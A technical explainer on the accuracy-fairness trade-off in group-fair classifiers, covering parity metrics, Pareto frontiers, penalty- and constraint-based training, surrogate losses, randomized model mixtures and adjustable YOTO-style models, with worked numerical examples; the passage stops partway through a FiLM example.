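# One adjustable model or many fixed ones: the accuracy-fairness trade-off in group-fair classification

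## Group fairness, accuracy and the frontier between them

A binary classifier is a computer model that sorts cases into two classes, such as loan applications into "approve" and "refuse", or defendants into "high risk" and "low risk". Developers usually build one by machine learning, fitting the model to past cases with known outcomes. Group fairness is a family of criteria that compare how a classifier treats different groups of people, such as men and women. Making a classifier treat groups more equally often causes it to make more mistakes overall, a pattern researchers call the accuracy-fairness trade-off.

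Most fair classifiers are fixed models. The developer chooses one compromise between accuracy and fairness before training, and changing it requires another training run. An adjustable model is trained once, and its user can change the compromise at inference, when the model makes decisions about new people. The usefulness of this option depends on how much accuracy is lost as fairness increases, and some researchers doubt that this trade-off exists.

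*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) traces arguments over such criteria to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers studying educational and employment tests found that their rival definitions of fairness could not all be satisfied at once. The argument revived in 2016 over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the developer, replied that equal fractions of Black and white defendants with the same score went on to reoffend. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan then proved that no score can satisfy both ProPublica's and Northpointe's standards of fairness when the groups reoffend at different rates, unless it predicts perfectly.

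### Measuring the gap between groups

Each person has features x (income, number of past convictions), a true label y, and a sensitive attribute a, such as sex or race. Here y and a are each either 1 or 0. From the features, the model computes a score, its estimate of the probability that y = 1. The prediction ŷ is 1 ("yes") if the score is above a threshold, often 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is the share of people for whom ŷ equals y. A "yes" can be bad for the person, as in COMPAS, where the positive label means reoffending.

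The demographic parity gap compares the groups' rates of positive decisions:

demographic parity gap = | P(ŷ = 1 | a = 1) − P(ŷ = 1 | a = 0) |

The equal opportunity gap makes the same comparison among people whose true label is positive, so it is a difference between true positive rates:

equal opportunity gap = | P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, a = 1) − P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, a = 0) |

Equalized odds is a stricter requirement. It covers people with a negative label too, so the groups must have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

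P(ŷ = 1 | y, a = 1) = P(ŷ = 1 | y, a = 0), for y = 1 and for y = 0

For a lender, a demographic parity gap of zero means approving the same share of men and women, regardless of who would repay. An auditor can compute this gap without knowing anyone's true label. An equal opportunity gap of zero means approving the same share of men and women among those who would repay, so checking it requires repayment records.

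All of these formulas count decisions, and a count jumps whenever someone's score crosses the threshold. Training methods need quantities that change smoothly, so developers put a smooth substitute into the training loss, as Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024) explain in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*. A common choice is the difference between the groups' average scores, called the soft gap. The hard gap is the difference between the groups' rates of actual decisions. The two gaps can be far apart. If everyone in one group scores 0.51 and everyone in the other scores 0.49, the soft gap is 0.02, while the hard gap at a threshold of 0.5 is 1.

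Demographic parity and equalized odds also pull against each other. Call the share of a group with y = 1 its base rate, p. The group's rate of positive decisions is then p × (true positive rate) + (1 − p) × (false positive rate). If equalized odds holds, both groups share the same two rates, and subtracting one group from the other leaves

demographic parity gap = (difference in base rates) × | true positive rate − false positive rate |

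When base rates differ between groups, a classifier that satisfies equalized odds has no parity gap only if it predicts "yes" equally often for people with positive and negative labels, which makes it useless. Smola and Smola prove the general version for scores. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) point out in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* that a classifier that satisfies equalized odds never has a larger parity gap than the labels.

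### A worked example

Suppose two groups of 100 people each apply for something, and 60 people in group 1 and 40 in group 0 are qualified (y = 1). A perfect classifier accepts exactly the qualified people, so its parity gap is 20 percentage points. Changing any of its decisions introduces an error and moves one group's acceptance rate by one point. Closing the gap therefore takes at least 20 errors among the 200 people, which lowers accuracy to 90% at best.

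There are several ways to make those 20 errors, and they differ a good deal on the other measures:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Difference in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 20 points | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses 20 qualified people in group 1 | 90% | 0 | 33 points | 0 |
| Accepts 20 unqualified people in group 0 | 90% | 0 | 0 | 33 points |
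| Does 10 of each | 90% | 0 | 17 points | 17 points |

If a gap of up to δ is acceptable (δ is the tolerance), fewer changes are necessary, and the best possible accuracy is

accuracy = 1 − (0.20 − δ)/2, for δ between 0 and 0.20

so that a tolerance of 10 points allows 95%. This is a special case of an inequality that Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved for every classifier: the two groups' error rates add up to at least the base-rate gap minus the demographic parity gap. The proof is short. Within a group, the error rate is at least the distance between the base rate and the rate of positive decisions. If the decision rates are close together and the base rates are far apart, those distances have to make up the difference.

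The division by two in the formula is correct only for groups of equal size. In Adult, a standard dataset of census records, Zhao and Gordon give base rates of 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, and men make up 67.3% of the people. With perfect knowledge of the labels, the way to reach parity with the fewest errors is to make them all in the smaller group. That means wrong positive decisions for 19.7% of the women, or about 6.4% of everyone in the dataset.

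The perfect classifier already has an equal opportunity gap of zero, so the example has no trade-off on that measure. Real classifiers are imperfect, however, and closing the gap can reduce their accuracy. Suppose the features identify the qualified people in group 1 exactly but don't distinguish between individuals in group 0, so everyone there gets a score of 0.4. The most accurate rule refuses all of group 0. It makes 40 errors, for an accuracy of 80%, and has an equal opportunity gap of 100 points. Accepting all of group 0 closes the gap but makes 60 errors, for an accuracy of 70%. This loss of accuracy comes from imperfect information, whereas demographic parity can reduce accuracy because of the base rates alone.

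Imperfect information also means that the gap can at first be reduced with little loss of accuracy. Refusing a person with a score of 0.48 is a mistake with probability 0.48, and accepting them is a mistake with probability 0.52, so switching from refusal to acceptance adds only 0.04 expected errors. For a person with a score of 0.1, the switch adds 0.8. A sensible method changes the borderline decisions first, and each further reduction in the gap adds more errors as those decisions run out.

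Zhao and Gordon's experiment on the Adult dataset is consistent with this. They trained a neural network with a fairness penalty of increasing weight. Without the penalty, its error rate was 15.7% and its parity gap was 18.9 points. At a penalty weight of 5, the gap fell to 3.2 points while the error rate rose by less than one point, to 16.6%. At a weight of 50, the error rate rose to 20.1%, but the gap shrank only to 2.8 points. Some of that last increase in error may be due to the training method, which is not guaranteed to find the best model available.

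### Dominance, frontier and trade-off curve

Researchers use terms from optimization to separate the limits of a method from the limits of the data. One model dominates another if it is at least as good in both accuracy and gap and strictly better in one of them. A model with accuracy 0.75 and gap 0.02 dominates one with 0.74 and 0.05, but neither it nor a model with 0.80 and 0.10 dominates the other. Wei and Niethammer (2021), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, define the front, or frontier, as the set of models that no other model dominates. Taufiq and colleagues describe the same frontier as a function that maps each level of accuracy to the smallest gap that any model in a given class can reach.

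The frontier depends on which models are allowed. Taufiq and colleagues fix a class, such as neural networks of a certain design. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, allow every decision rule based on the features, including rules that use the sensitive attribute. They prove that the frontier then consists of group-specific thresholds on the probability of a positive label. They also prove that its position depends on the population, the fairness measure, and what the decision maker and the people concerned gain or lose from each outcome, but not on the technique that produced the classifier.

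A trade-off curve shows the pairs of accuracy and gap that one method reaches. It can lie well behind the frontier, for example because the model is poorly chosen or data are scarce. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, worked out the effect of limited data for linear regression, measuring unfairness as the difference between the groups' prediction errors. A model fitted to a finite sample misses the point its designer aimed for, which can raise one group's error while lowering the other's. So when two methods give different curves on the same data, at least one of them falls short of the frontier, and the steepness of a single curve is weak evidence about the steepness of the frontier.

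Comparing whole curves calls for a single number, and a common choice is the hypervolume. Pick a bad reference point, such as accuracy 0.70 and gap 0.20. Each model on the curve dominates a rectangle that stretches from its own position back to the reference point, and the hypervolume is the area that the rectangles cover together. Larger is better. For a curve with two models:

- accuracy 0.80, gap 0.10: (0.80 − 0.70) × (0.20 − 0.10) = 0.010
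- accuracy 0.75, gap 0.02: (0.75 − 0.70) × (0.20 − 0.02) = 0.009
- overlap of the two rectangles: 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

The hypervolume is 0.010 + 0.009 − 0.005 = 0.014.

Evaluators choose the reference point freely, and their choice can change which model has the larger hypervolume, so a hypervolume reported without its reference point is almost meaningless. With a reference gap of 0.20, the more accurate model taken alone has an area of 0.010, and the fairer model taken alone has 0.009. With a reference gap of 0.15, the areas are 0.005 and 0.0065, so the fairer model scores higher.

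### Whether the trade-off is real

The case for an inherent trade-off starts from base rates. If the labels are more often positive in one group, equal rates of positive decisions must conflict with some of the labels, and no algorithm can violate Zhao and Gordon's inequality. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) treats the limit as a property of the data that can be estimated. Its method needs only each person's group and probability of a positive label, and it returns the lowest possible error for each size of gap allowed between groups. That error depends sharply on the data distribution, the fairness measure and the gap allowed. The mathematics is hard to dispute, and the objections concern the choice of measure, the quality of the labels, and how close real systems are to the limit.

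*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) distinguishes demographic parity, which tends to reduce accuracy, from criteria that compare error rates, which developers can often meet with little or no loss of accuracy, though not always, as the example with uninformative features shows. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, go further and argue that accuracy and fairness are complements. They consider scores that are calibrated overall, meaning that about 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 have a positive label. They take a weighted sum of two kinds of unfairness: differences in outcome between groups at the same score, and differences in score between groups with the same outcome. This sum equals the model's mean squared error multiplied by the difference between a group's share of the positive cases and its share of the negative cases. In the example of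 two groups of 100, group 1 makes up 60% of the positives and 40% of the negatives, so the sum is a fifth of the mean squared error, and a model with half the error has half the unfairness.

That is a net total, so unfairness in opposite directions cancels out. It also does not measure demographic parity, since the perfect classifier has a total of zero but still has a parity gap of 20 points.

The objection about labels is that accuracy is only as good as the record it is measured against. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, fitted a range of fairness-adjusted models to the COMPAS data and found, as usual, that accuracy was lower wherever the difference in selection rates was smaller. They dispute what this loss means because the label records rearrest, and arrests reflect policing as well as crime. A model that agrees less with arrest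 records may therefore agree better with actual offending. They also note that reliable figures exist only for who gets arrested, not for who commits crimes. The measured loss of accuracy is therefore doubtful, but nobody can use this dataset to confirm that the true loss is zero.

Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, give the objection a causal form. They imagine a world in which the sensitive attribute has no effect on the outcome, directly or through other features. Base rates are equal in that world, so the trade-off disappears. They then transform real data, including US mortgage records, to approximate it, and report that models satisfy the fairness measures on the transformed data without losing predictive performance. The argument assumes that differences in base rates come entirely from discrimination and faulty data collection.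 To someone who rejects that assumption, the result shows only that models can be accurate on labels the researchers have altered.

Demographic parity does not necessarily correct for biased labels. Suppose group 0 in the worked example really has 60 qualified people, but the records wrongly list 20 of them as unqualified. A classifier that matches the records perfectly refuses those 20, so its real accuracy is 90%. A classifier that also accepts exactly those 20 has no parity gap and is always right, although it scores only 90% against the records. But parity determines only how many people to accept. If the classifier picks the extra 20 at random from the 60 people listed as unqualified, it will find about 7 of those wrongly listed, and real accuracy will drop to about 87%. The extra acceptances raise real accuracy only if more than half of them go to people wrongly listed as unqualified.

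It is usually unknown how much bias of this kind real datasets contain, but a small amount would be enough to matter. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) flipped some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels before training. Even a flip factor of 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, noticeably changed the models' fairness, and label bias had a clearly larger effect than shrinking the group's share of the data.

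The remaining objection is that, in practice, a frontier only forces a choice on those who have reached it. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, studied property tax assessments with data on 26 million sales in 2,844 US counties. They measured unfairness as regressivity, the tendency to overtax cheap homes relative to expensive ones. When they added property features to simulated assessment models, gains in accuracy and fairness coincided more than 99% of the time. Assessors there work with sparse data and simple methods, which leaves plenty of room to improve both. This is a regression task with its own fairness measure, so the 99% figure does not carry over to group-fair classification. But in group-fair classification too, better features can move the whole frontier, and a model behind the frontier can gain in both accuracy and fairness.

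In classification, the trade-off also depends on the size of the initial gap between groups. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied one threshold-adjusting tool across eight evaluations, from bail data to student grades. The tool reduced disparity in 9 of the 14 cases where the demographic parity gap began above 0.2, and increased it in 3 of the 4 where the gap began below 0.05. Narla's thresholds maximize balanced accuracy, which gives the positive and negative classes equal weight, so any fall in ordinary accuracy is partly due to that objective and not only to the fairness constraint.

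When the base rates in the recorded labels differ between groups, demographic parity requires some minimum loss of accuracy on those labels. The loss can be small, as it was over most of the range on Adult, and whether it matters depends on what the labels record.

### The datasets

Seven public datasets recur in experiments on fixed and adjustable models. Adult has been used the longest and has 45,222 usable records in Zhao and Gordon's version. Critics of its age and construction have promoted newer data from the American Community Survey (ACS), a large yearly survey by the US Census Bureau. Narla's national income sample from it has 1,589,032 records. COMPAS covers only 6,172 defendants, so any gap measured on it is noisy.

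| Dataset | Contents | Label to predict | Typical sensitive attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Adults in 1994 US census data | Income of $50,000 a year or more | Sex |
| KDD Census | People in US population surveys from 1994 and 1995 | Income above $50,000 a year | Sex or race |
| ACS Income | Working adults in the American Community Survey | Income above $50,000 a year | Sex or race |
| ACS Employment | Respondents to the same survey | Whether the person has a job | Sex or race |
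| COMPAS | Defendants in Broward County, Florida | Rearrest within two years | Race |
| CelebA | About 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces | One of 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as smiling | Sex |
| UTKFace | More than 20,000 face photographs with age, sex and ethnicity labels | One of those labels, in two classes | Another of those labels |

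## Fixed models: how fairness-constrained training settles on one trade-off

The usual way to make a classifier fairer is to change what training minimizes. Ordinary training minimizes a prediction loss, and fair training adds a penalty for treating the groups differently:

L = L_ce + λ × L_fair

L_ce is the cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. For each person, it equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. L_fair is a smooth measure of unfairness, often the soft gap. The trade-off weight λ sets how much unfairness counts relative to prediction errors. Wei and Niethammer observe that almost all methods that intervene during training minimize a sum of this form.

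### From a batch of people to a set of weights

The weights of a neural network are the numbers that turn a person's features into a score. Training starts from random weights and repeats a short cycle:

1. Draw a batch of people from the training data and compute their scores.
2. Compute L_ce and L_fair for the batch, and add them up using λ.
3. Compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change of the weights would raise L fastest.
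4. Move the weights a small step in the opposite direction.

Suppose a batch has four people. The two in group 1 have scores of 0.8 and 0.6, and the two in group 0 have scores of 0.5 and 0.3. The group averages are 0.7 and 0.4, so the soft gap is 0.3. Take the person in group 1 with the score of 0.6, whose true label is positive. The network first produces a raw output, which can be any number, and then squeezes it into a score between 0 and 1. Raising this person's raw output by a tiny amount changes the average cross-entropy at a rate of (0.6 − 1)/4 = −0.10, which is an improvement. It also changes the soft gap at a rate of 0.6 × 0.4/2 = +0.12, which makes the gap wider. The total effect on the loss is

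−0.10 + 0.12λ

With λ = 0.5 this is −0.04, so the next step pushes the score up. With λ = 1 it is +0.02, so the next step pushes the score down, even though the person, the features and the current model are the same.

After thousands of such steps, training levels off roughly where the two gradients cancel, so that the gradient of L_ce equals −λ times the gradient of L_fair. A different λ puts this balance at different weights. Once trained, the model computes scores from the features and the weights alone, with no λ left to adjust. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Debias Once*, describe such a model as a single point in weight space, which has one dimension for every weight. To get a range of trade-offs from fixed models, they trained 20 networks from scratch, with λ going up to 1 in steps of 0.05.

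In theory, varying λ covers the full range of trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) analyses an institution that sets acceptance rules for two groups, with a penalty for unequal treatment weighted by λ. The best rule ignores fairness at λ = 0 and approaches full equality as λ grows without limit. Actual training follows this pattern less closely, as an early penalty method shows.

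The prejudice remover, which Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012) presented in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, uses mutual information as its penalty. Mutual information measures how much a person's group reveals about the decision, and it is zero when the two are independent. The developer chooses the penalty weight in advance. Kamishima and colleagues added the penalty to logistic regression, a simple model that scores people by a weighted sum of their features, and tested it on 16,281 records from Adult:

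| Penalty weight | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary logistic regression) | 85.1% | 18.9 points |
| 5 | 84.2% | 14.3 points |
| 15 | 80.1% | 5.0 points |
| 30 | 76.9% | 1.0 point |

The result in the last row, at a weight of 30, is worse than it looks, because about 24% of the people in these records have high incomes, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would be right about 76% of the time. At that weight, the model closed the gap mainly by no longer distinguishing people with high incomes from those with low incomes. On artificial data, weights above 200 gave unstable results because the loss then has many local minima, where training can get stuck before it reaches the best solution.

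### Constraints, adversaries and chosen targets

With a penalty, the developer picks λ and then finds out how large the gap is, whereas with a constraint, the developer sets the largest acceptable gap and an algorithm looks for the λ that produces it. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) does this by reducing the problem to a series of ordinary classification problems in which some mistakes are weighted more heavily than others. The algorithm trains the classifier with the lowest weighted error, compares its decisions with the acceptable gap, and increases the weight against decisions that widen the gap. It then repeats these steps with the new weights.

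Suppose the groups are equally large, each mistake has a loss of 1, and the procedure has so far added 0.2 to the loss for accepting anyone in group 1 and subtracted 0.2 for group 0. For a person who is qualified with probability p, refusal has an expected loss of p, and acceptance has an expected loss of 1 − p plus the adjustment. The policy with the lowest expected loss therefore accepts people in group 1 when p is above 0.6 and people in group 0 when p is above 0.4. If the gap still exceeds the tolerance, the procedure increases the adjustment. A classifier that doesn't use the sensitive attribute as an input can follow this policy only to the extent that the other features predict a person's group.

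The procedure returns an average over the classifiers from all the rounds, which works by picking one of them at random for each decision. The developer must choose the fairness measure and the tolerance before training, and Agarwal and colleagues reran the procedure for every tolerance they tried between 0.001 and 0.1. On held-out data from Adult, COMPAS and two other datasets, their method generally matched or dominated three older methods.

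Adversarial debiasing uses a second network instead of a formula for the fairness gap. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) train this network, the adversary, to predict a person's group from the classifier's output. Each update to the classifier starts from the gradient of its prediction loss, removes the part that would make the adversary's task easier, and subtracts the weighted gradient of the adversary's loss to make that task harder. The adversary's inputs determine the fairness measure. Giving it only the classifier's output enforces demographic parity, adding the true label enforces equalized odds, and training it only on positive cases enforces equal opportunity. The developer has to choose these inputs and the adversary's weight in advance, although the weight may vary during training. On the Adult dataset, the method came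 within 1% of equalized odds.

The developer cannot tell from any of these weights where on the frontier the model will end up. Exact Pareto Optimal search (EPO) trains the model toward a chosen point. As Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2020) explain in *Learning the Pareto Front with HyperNetworks*, the developer specifies a preference between the two losses, which fixes their ratio. In their version, a preference of 0.8 for prediction and 0.2 for fairness means that 0.8 × prediction loss should equal 0.2 × fairness loss, so the fairness loss is four times as large. Each step of EPO combines the two gradients to move the model toward both the frontier and this ratio, even if one of the losses has to rise for a while. If no model on the frontier has this ratio, EPO moves toward the closest model on the frontier. The developer has to choose the exact preference before training and train a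 separate model for each preference. A ratio of losses is also an awkward target for a developer who has to keep a gap to at most 5 points.

FairBiNN, a 2024 method, uses bi-level optimization, in which the solution to one optimization problem is a constraint on another. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, note that a parameter chosen beforehand controls FairBiNN's trade-off. When they compared trade-off curves, each point for FairBiNN and EPO came from a separate training run.

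### Why a grid of λ values covers the frontier badly

A developer who wants several compromises to choose from can train a fixed model for each of several values of λ. Equal steps in λ rarely give equal steps in the gap. For example, if reducing the gap to g adds 0.001/g to the prediction loss along the frontier, training minimizes 0.001/g + λg, and the solution is g = √(0.001/λ). Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.2 then reduces the gap from 10 points to 7.1, while raising it from 0.9 to 1.0 reduces the gap only from 3.3 to 3.2.

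In Zhao and Gordon's results on Adult, a penalty weight of 50 narrowed the gap hardly more than a weight of 5. This suggests that evenly spaced weights can produce clumps of similar models on real data. A grid from 0 to 50 in steps of 5 would give one model with a gap of 18.9 points and probably ten others with gaps within half a point of each other. Wei and Niethammer warn of such clumps for evenly spaced weights between 0 and 1, and space their own weights roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. This helps, but the right spacing depends on the shape of the frontier, which the developer doesn't know before training.

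A finer grid cannot fix a different defect, which is that a weighted sum reaches only the convex part of the frontier. Take three models, none of which dominates another:

| Model | Error | Gap | Error + λ × gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 + 0.20λ |
| Middle | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.16 + 0.12λ |
| Fair | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

The middle model beats the accurate one only if λ is above 0.75, and it beats the fair one only if λ is below 0.33. No value of λ satisfies both conditions, so training never picks the middle model. It switches directly from the accurate model to the fair one as λ rises past 0.5.

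Wei and Niethammer avoid this with Chebyshev scalarization, which minimizes the larger of the two weighted losses instead of their sum. They first rescale each loss to run from 0 to 1. In the example, the accurate model then has losses of 0 and 1, the middle model 0.6 and 0.6, and the fair model 1 and 0. With equal weights of 0.5, the larger weighted loss is 0.3 for the middle model and 0.5 for the other two, so the method selects the middle model.

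It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Navon and colleagues mention the same defect but find that weighted sums tend to work well. *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) traded overall error against the error of the worst-off group on data from a Portuguese bank. The trade-off curve was convex for cross-entropy, as theory predicts, and had a similar shape for classification error. However, this result comes from one dataset and a different fairness measure, and no such theory predicts a convex curve for the soft gap of a neural network.

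Grid search also becomes impractical as the number of groups grows. With two groups and demographic parity, the grid-search version of Agarwal and colleagues' method searches only one dimension. With four groups, it would have to search three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds, which they consider too computationally demanding.

### When the soft gap is zero and the hard gap is not

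All of this assumes that a low L_fair means a small gap in the model's decisions. Suppose everyone in group 1 has a score of 0.6, while half of group 0 has 0.9 and the other half 0.3. Both groups average 0.6, so the soft gap is 0. At a threshold of 0.5, the model accepts all of group 1 but only half of group 0, so the hard gap is 50 points. Raising λ does not help, because the penalty is already at its minimum.

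The prejudice remover has the same weakness, because it computes mutual information from the groups' average scores. Whether adversarial debiasing shares it depends on the adversary. A flexible adversary could learn that a score of 0.6 always means group 1, but one that can only multiply the score by a single weight would learn nothing about group membership, because the averages are equal. The reductions approach avoids the problem by checking the classifier's decisions against the tolerance.

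In *Fairness Constraints*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015) used one such substitute and promised "fine-grained control" over fairness. Their constraint limits the covariance between a person's group and the model's raw output, which is positive for a "yes" and negative for a "no". This amounts to limiting the difference between the groups' average raw outputs. The best-known criticism of such substitutes, *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020), shows that a classifier can satisfy this constraint perfectly and still be very unfair.

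One reason is that the constraint ignores the intercept, a constant the model adds to everyone's output. Suppose everyone in group 1 has an output of 1, and group 0 is split evenly between 3 and −1. Both groups average 1, but the model accepts 100% of group 1 and 50% of group 0. If the intercept rises by 2, the model accepts everyone and the gap disappears. If it instead falls by 2, the model accepts nobody in group 1 and half of group 0. The constraint has the same value for all three models.

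Lohaus and colleagues also found that the constraint had almost no effect on complex models. On a sample from Adult, tightening it reduced the gap only when they kept the model simple. A complex model can satisfy the constraint by changing its output for a few people, leaving most decisions unchanged. Other substitutes did not do much better. One came with a guarantee, but on the example dataset no classifier could meet its conditions for any symmetric tolerance up to 1.13, which is already more than the largest possible gap of 1.

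Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, trace much of the trouble with surrogates to people far from the decision boundary. If ten people in group 1 each have an output of 1, and group 0 has one person at 19 and nine at −1, both averages are 1. But 100% of group 1 and only 10% of group 0 have positive outputs, so the one extreme output hides a gap of 90 percentage points.

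Researchers have replied with better substitutes and with better searches:

- Yao and colleagues use a bounded, S-shaped function, so that no single person can count for much. They report fairer and more stable results on three datasets, with comparable accuracy.
- Kim, Ohn and colleagues (2022), in *SLIDE*, designed a substitute for which the trained model satisfies the true constraint as the amount of data grows.
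- Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, impose a strict limit on a steep function that closely follows the jump from "no" to "yes".
- Lohaus and colleagues keep a simple substitute but search over λ until the true gap is small. They prove that, under mild conditions, the true gap changes continuously with λ, so a search that starts with one group favoured and ends with the other favoured must pass through zero. Every λ they try requires another training run.

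Steep functions help because they push scores toward 0 or 1. If every score lies within γ of 0 or 1, each score differs from its decision by at most γ, and each group's average score differs from its average decision by at most γ. The hard gap is therefore at most the soft gap plus 2γ. In the example with scores of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3, γ is 0.4, so the bound allows the gaps to differ by 80 points, which is too loose to be useful. If all scores were within 0.02 of 0 or 1, the two gaps could differ by at most 4 points.

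Closer substitutes can produce models whose parity is easily lost. In experiments for *Fair and Accurate Regression* (2024), tight constraints on the gap tended to produce models that placed many people very near the threshold. Such a model can satisfy parity on the training data but violate it after a slight change in the inputs. Whatever the penalty, the developer therefore needs to measure the hard gap on data not used in training.

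### Two fixed models and a coin

The distinction between fixed and adjustable models is not entirely sharp, because a developer can combine two fixed models, one fairer and one more accurate, into an adjustable system. For each person, the system chooses a model at random, using the fairer one with probability q and the more accurate one otherwise. The developer can change q at any time without retraining.

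Its performance follows from a rule that Agarwal and colleagues use for their randomized classifiers: the error and the groups' acceptance rates of a random mixture are weighted averages of those of its parts. The application to two fixed models is a derivation from that rule, with invented numbers, and not a published experiment. Let the signed gap be group 1's acceptance rate minus group 0's. Then

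accuracy = (1 − q) × accuracy of the accurate model + q × accuracy of the fair model

signed gap = (1 − q) × signed gap of the accurate model + q × signed gap of the fair model

Suppose the accurate model is 85% accurate with a signed gap of +18 points, and the fair model is 81% accurate with a signed gap of −2 points because it slightly overcorrects.

| q | Accuracy | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | +18 points |
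| 0.25 | 84.0% | +13 points |
| 0.5 | 83.0% | +8 points |
| 0.9 | 81.4% | 0 |
| 1 | 81.0% | −2 points |

As q changes, the system's accuracy and gap move along a straight line between those of the two models. The models' gaps of 18 and 2 points have opposite signs, so at q = 0.9 they cancel, and the system has no gap while being more accurate than the fair model. Averaging the absolute gaps would wrongly give 3.6 points. The same rule covers the equal opportunity gap, since true positive rates also average.

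Mixing two models can even outperform a model that no λ selects. In the earlier example with three models, using the accurate model half the time and the fair model the other half gives an error of 0.15 and a gap of 0.10, both lower than the middle model's 0.16 and 0.12. The convexity problem is therefore serious only for developers who rule out randomization.

How good the line is depends on its endpoints. If the gaps of Zhao and Gordon's models with no penalty and with a penalty weight of 50 favour the same group, choosing between the two models at random can reach a gap of 3.2 points at an error rate of about 20.0%. Their model with a weight of 5 has the same gap and an error rate of 16.6%. If that model is the fair endpoint instead, random choice can reach every gap from 18.9 down to 3.2 points for at most 0.9 points of extra error. Two well-chosen fixed models are therefore a demanding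 baseline, and the only advantage of an adjustable model that does no better than the line between them is that it avoids choosing between models at random.

That freedom may be valuable, because the coin makes decisions arbitrary for everyone on whom the two models disagree. In the example, the signed gaps differ by 20 points, so with groups of equal size the models must disagree on at least 10% of people. Two identical applicants on whom the models disagree have a 50% chance of getting different answers at q = 0.5, and an 18% chance at q = 0.9. A refused applicant could also apply again and hope for the other model. The developer can prevent this by drawing once per person and storing the result, but identical applicants could still get different answers. Agarwal and colleagues accept that a deterministic classifier is sometimes preferable, even if it is less accurate or modestly exceeds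 the permitted gap.

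## Adjustable models that take the trade-off weight as an input

A network can offer many compromises between accuracy and fairness without randomizing its decisions if it takes the trade-off weight λ as an input alongside the person's features x. It computes a score h(x, λ), and the user changes the compromise by changing λ. For a fixed λ, the score depends only on x, so applicants with identical features get the same answer.

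The training technique comes from *You Only Train Once*, a 2020 paper by Dosovitskiy and Djolonga, and is usually called YOTO or loss-conditional training. The paper doesn't address fairness, and applies the technique to generating images, compressing images and redrawing photographs in an artist's style. In compression, one user may want a smaller file and another a sharper picture. Dosovitskiy (2020) argues in *Optimizing Multiple Loss Functions with Loss-Conditional Training* that training a separate model for each balance is wasteful, because the models solve closely related problems and could share most of what they learn. *Training Over a Distribution of Hyperparameters for Enhanced Performance and Adaptability* (2024) applies the technique to classification with imbalanced classes, and Taufiq and colleagues adapted it to group fairness.

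### Training on many trade-offs at once

YOTO uses the same training cycle as a fixed model but draws a new value of λ at random for each batch of people. The network computes each person's score h(x, λ) from their features x and this λ, and the loss L_ce + λ × L_fair uses the same value.

Over many batches, this minimizes an average over all the values of λ:

average over λ of [ L_ce(h(·, λ)) + λ × L_fair(h(·, λ)) ]

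λ has to enter in both places. If the network did not receive λ as an input, it would give the same scores whatever the draw, and the average would reduce to L_ce + (mean λ) × L_fair. That is the loss of a fixed model. If λ were an input but the loss always used the same weight, the network would have no reason to respond to the input.

The distribution of λ determines how often the network trains on each trade-off. Taufiq and colleagues use a log-uniform distribution from 0.000001 to 10. This range spans seven factors of ten, each equally likely, so on average one batch in seven has a λ above 1. With a uniform distribution from 0 to 10, nine in ten would have a λ above 1, and the network would train little on the low values that favor accuracy, where small changes in λ can matter most.

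Even so, large values of λ strongly influence training. Lowering the soft gap by one point reduces the loss by 0.1 when λ is 10, but only by 0.0001 when λ is 0.01. Under the log-uniform distribution, one-seventh of the batches have λ above 1, and they account for 90% of the total weight on the fairness penalty. The parameters shared across all settings may therefore suit settings that favor fairness better than those that favor accuracy.

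### Scaling and shifting hidden features

Between its inputs and its score, a neural network computes layers of intermediate numbers, called hidden features. YOTO changes these with feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM). Two small conditioning networks take λ and return a scale s and a shift m for each hidden feature f. The main network then replaces f with

f′ = s(λ) × f + m(λ)

and carries on as usual. Training adjusts the main network and the conditioning networks together.

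For example, suppose a network has two hidden features. The first reflects a person's qualifications, and the second reflects working hours, which in this example are longer for men. The raw output is the sum of the two features minus 2. A man and a woman with equal qualifications have features of (2.0, 1.5) and (2.0, −0.5). With invented scales and shifts, two settings give these results:

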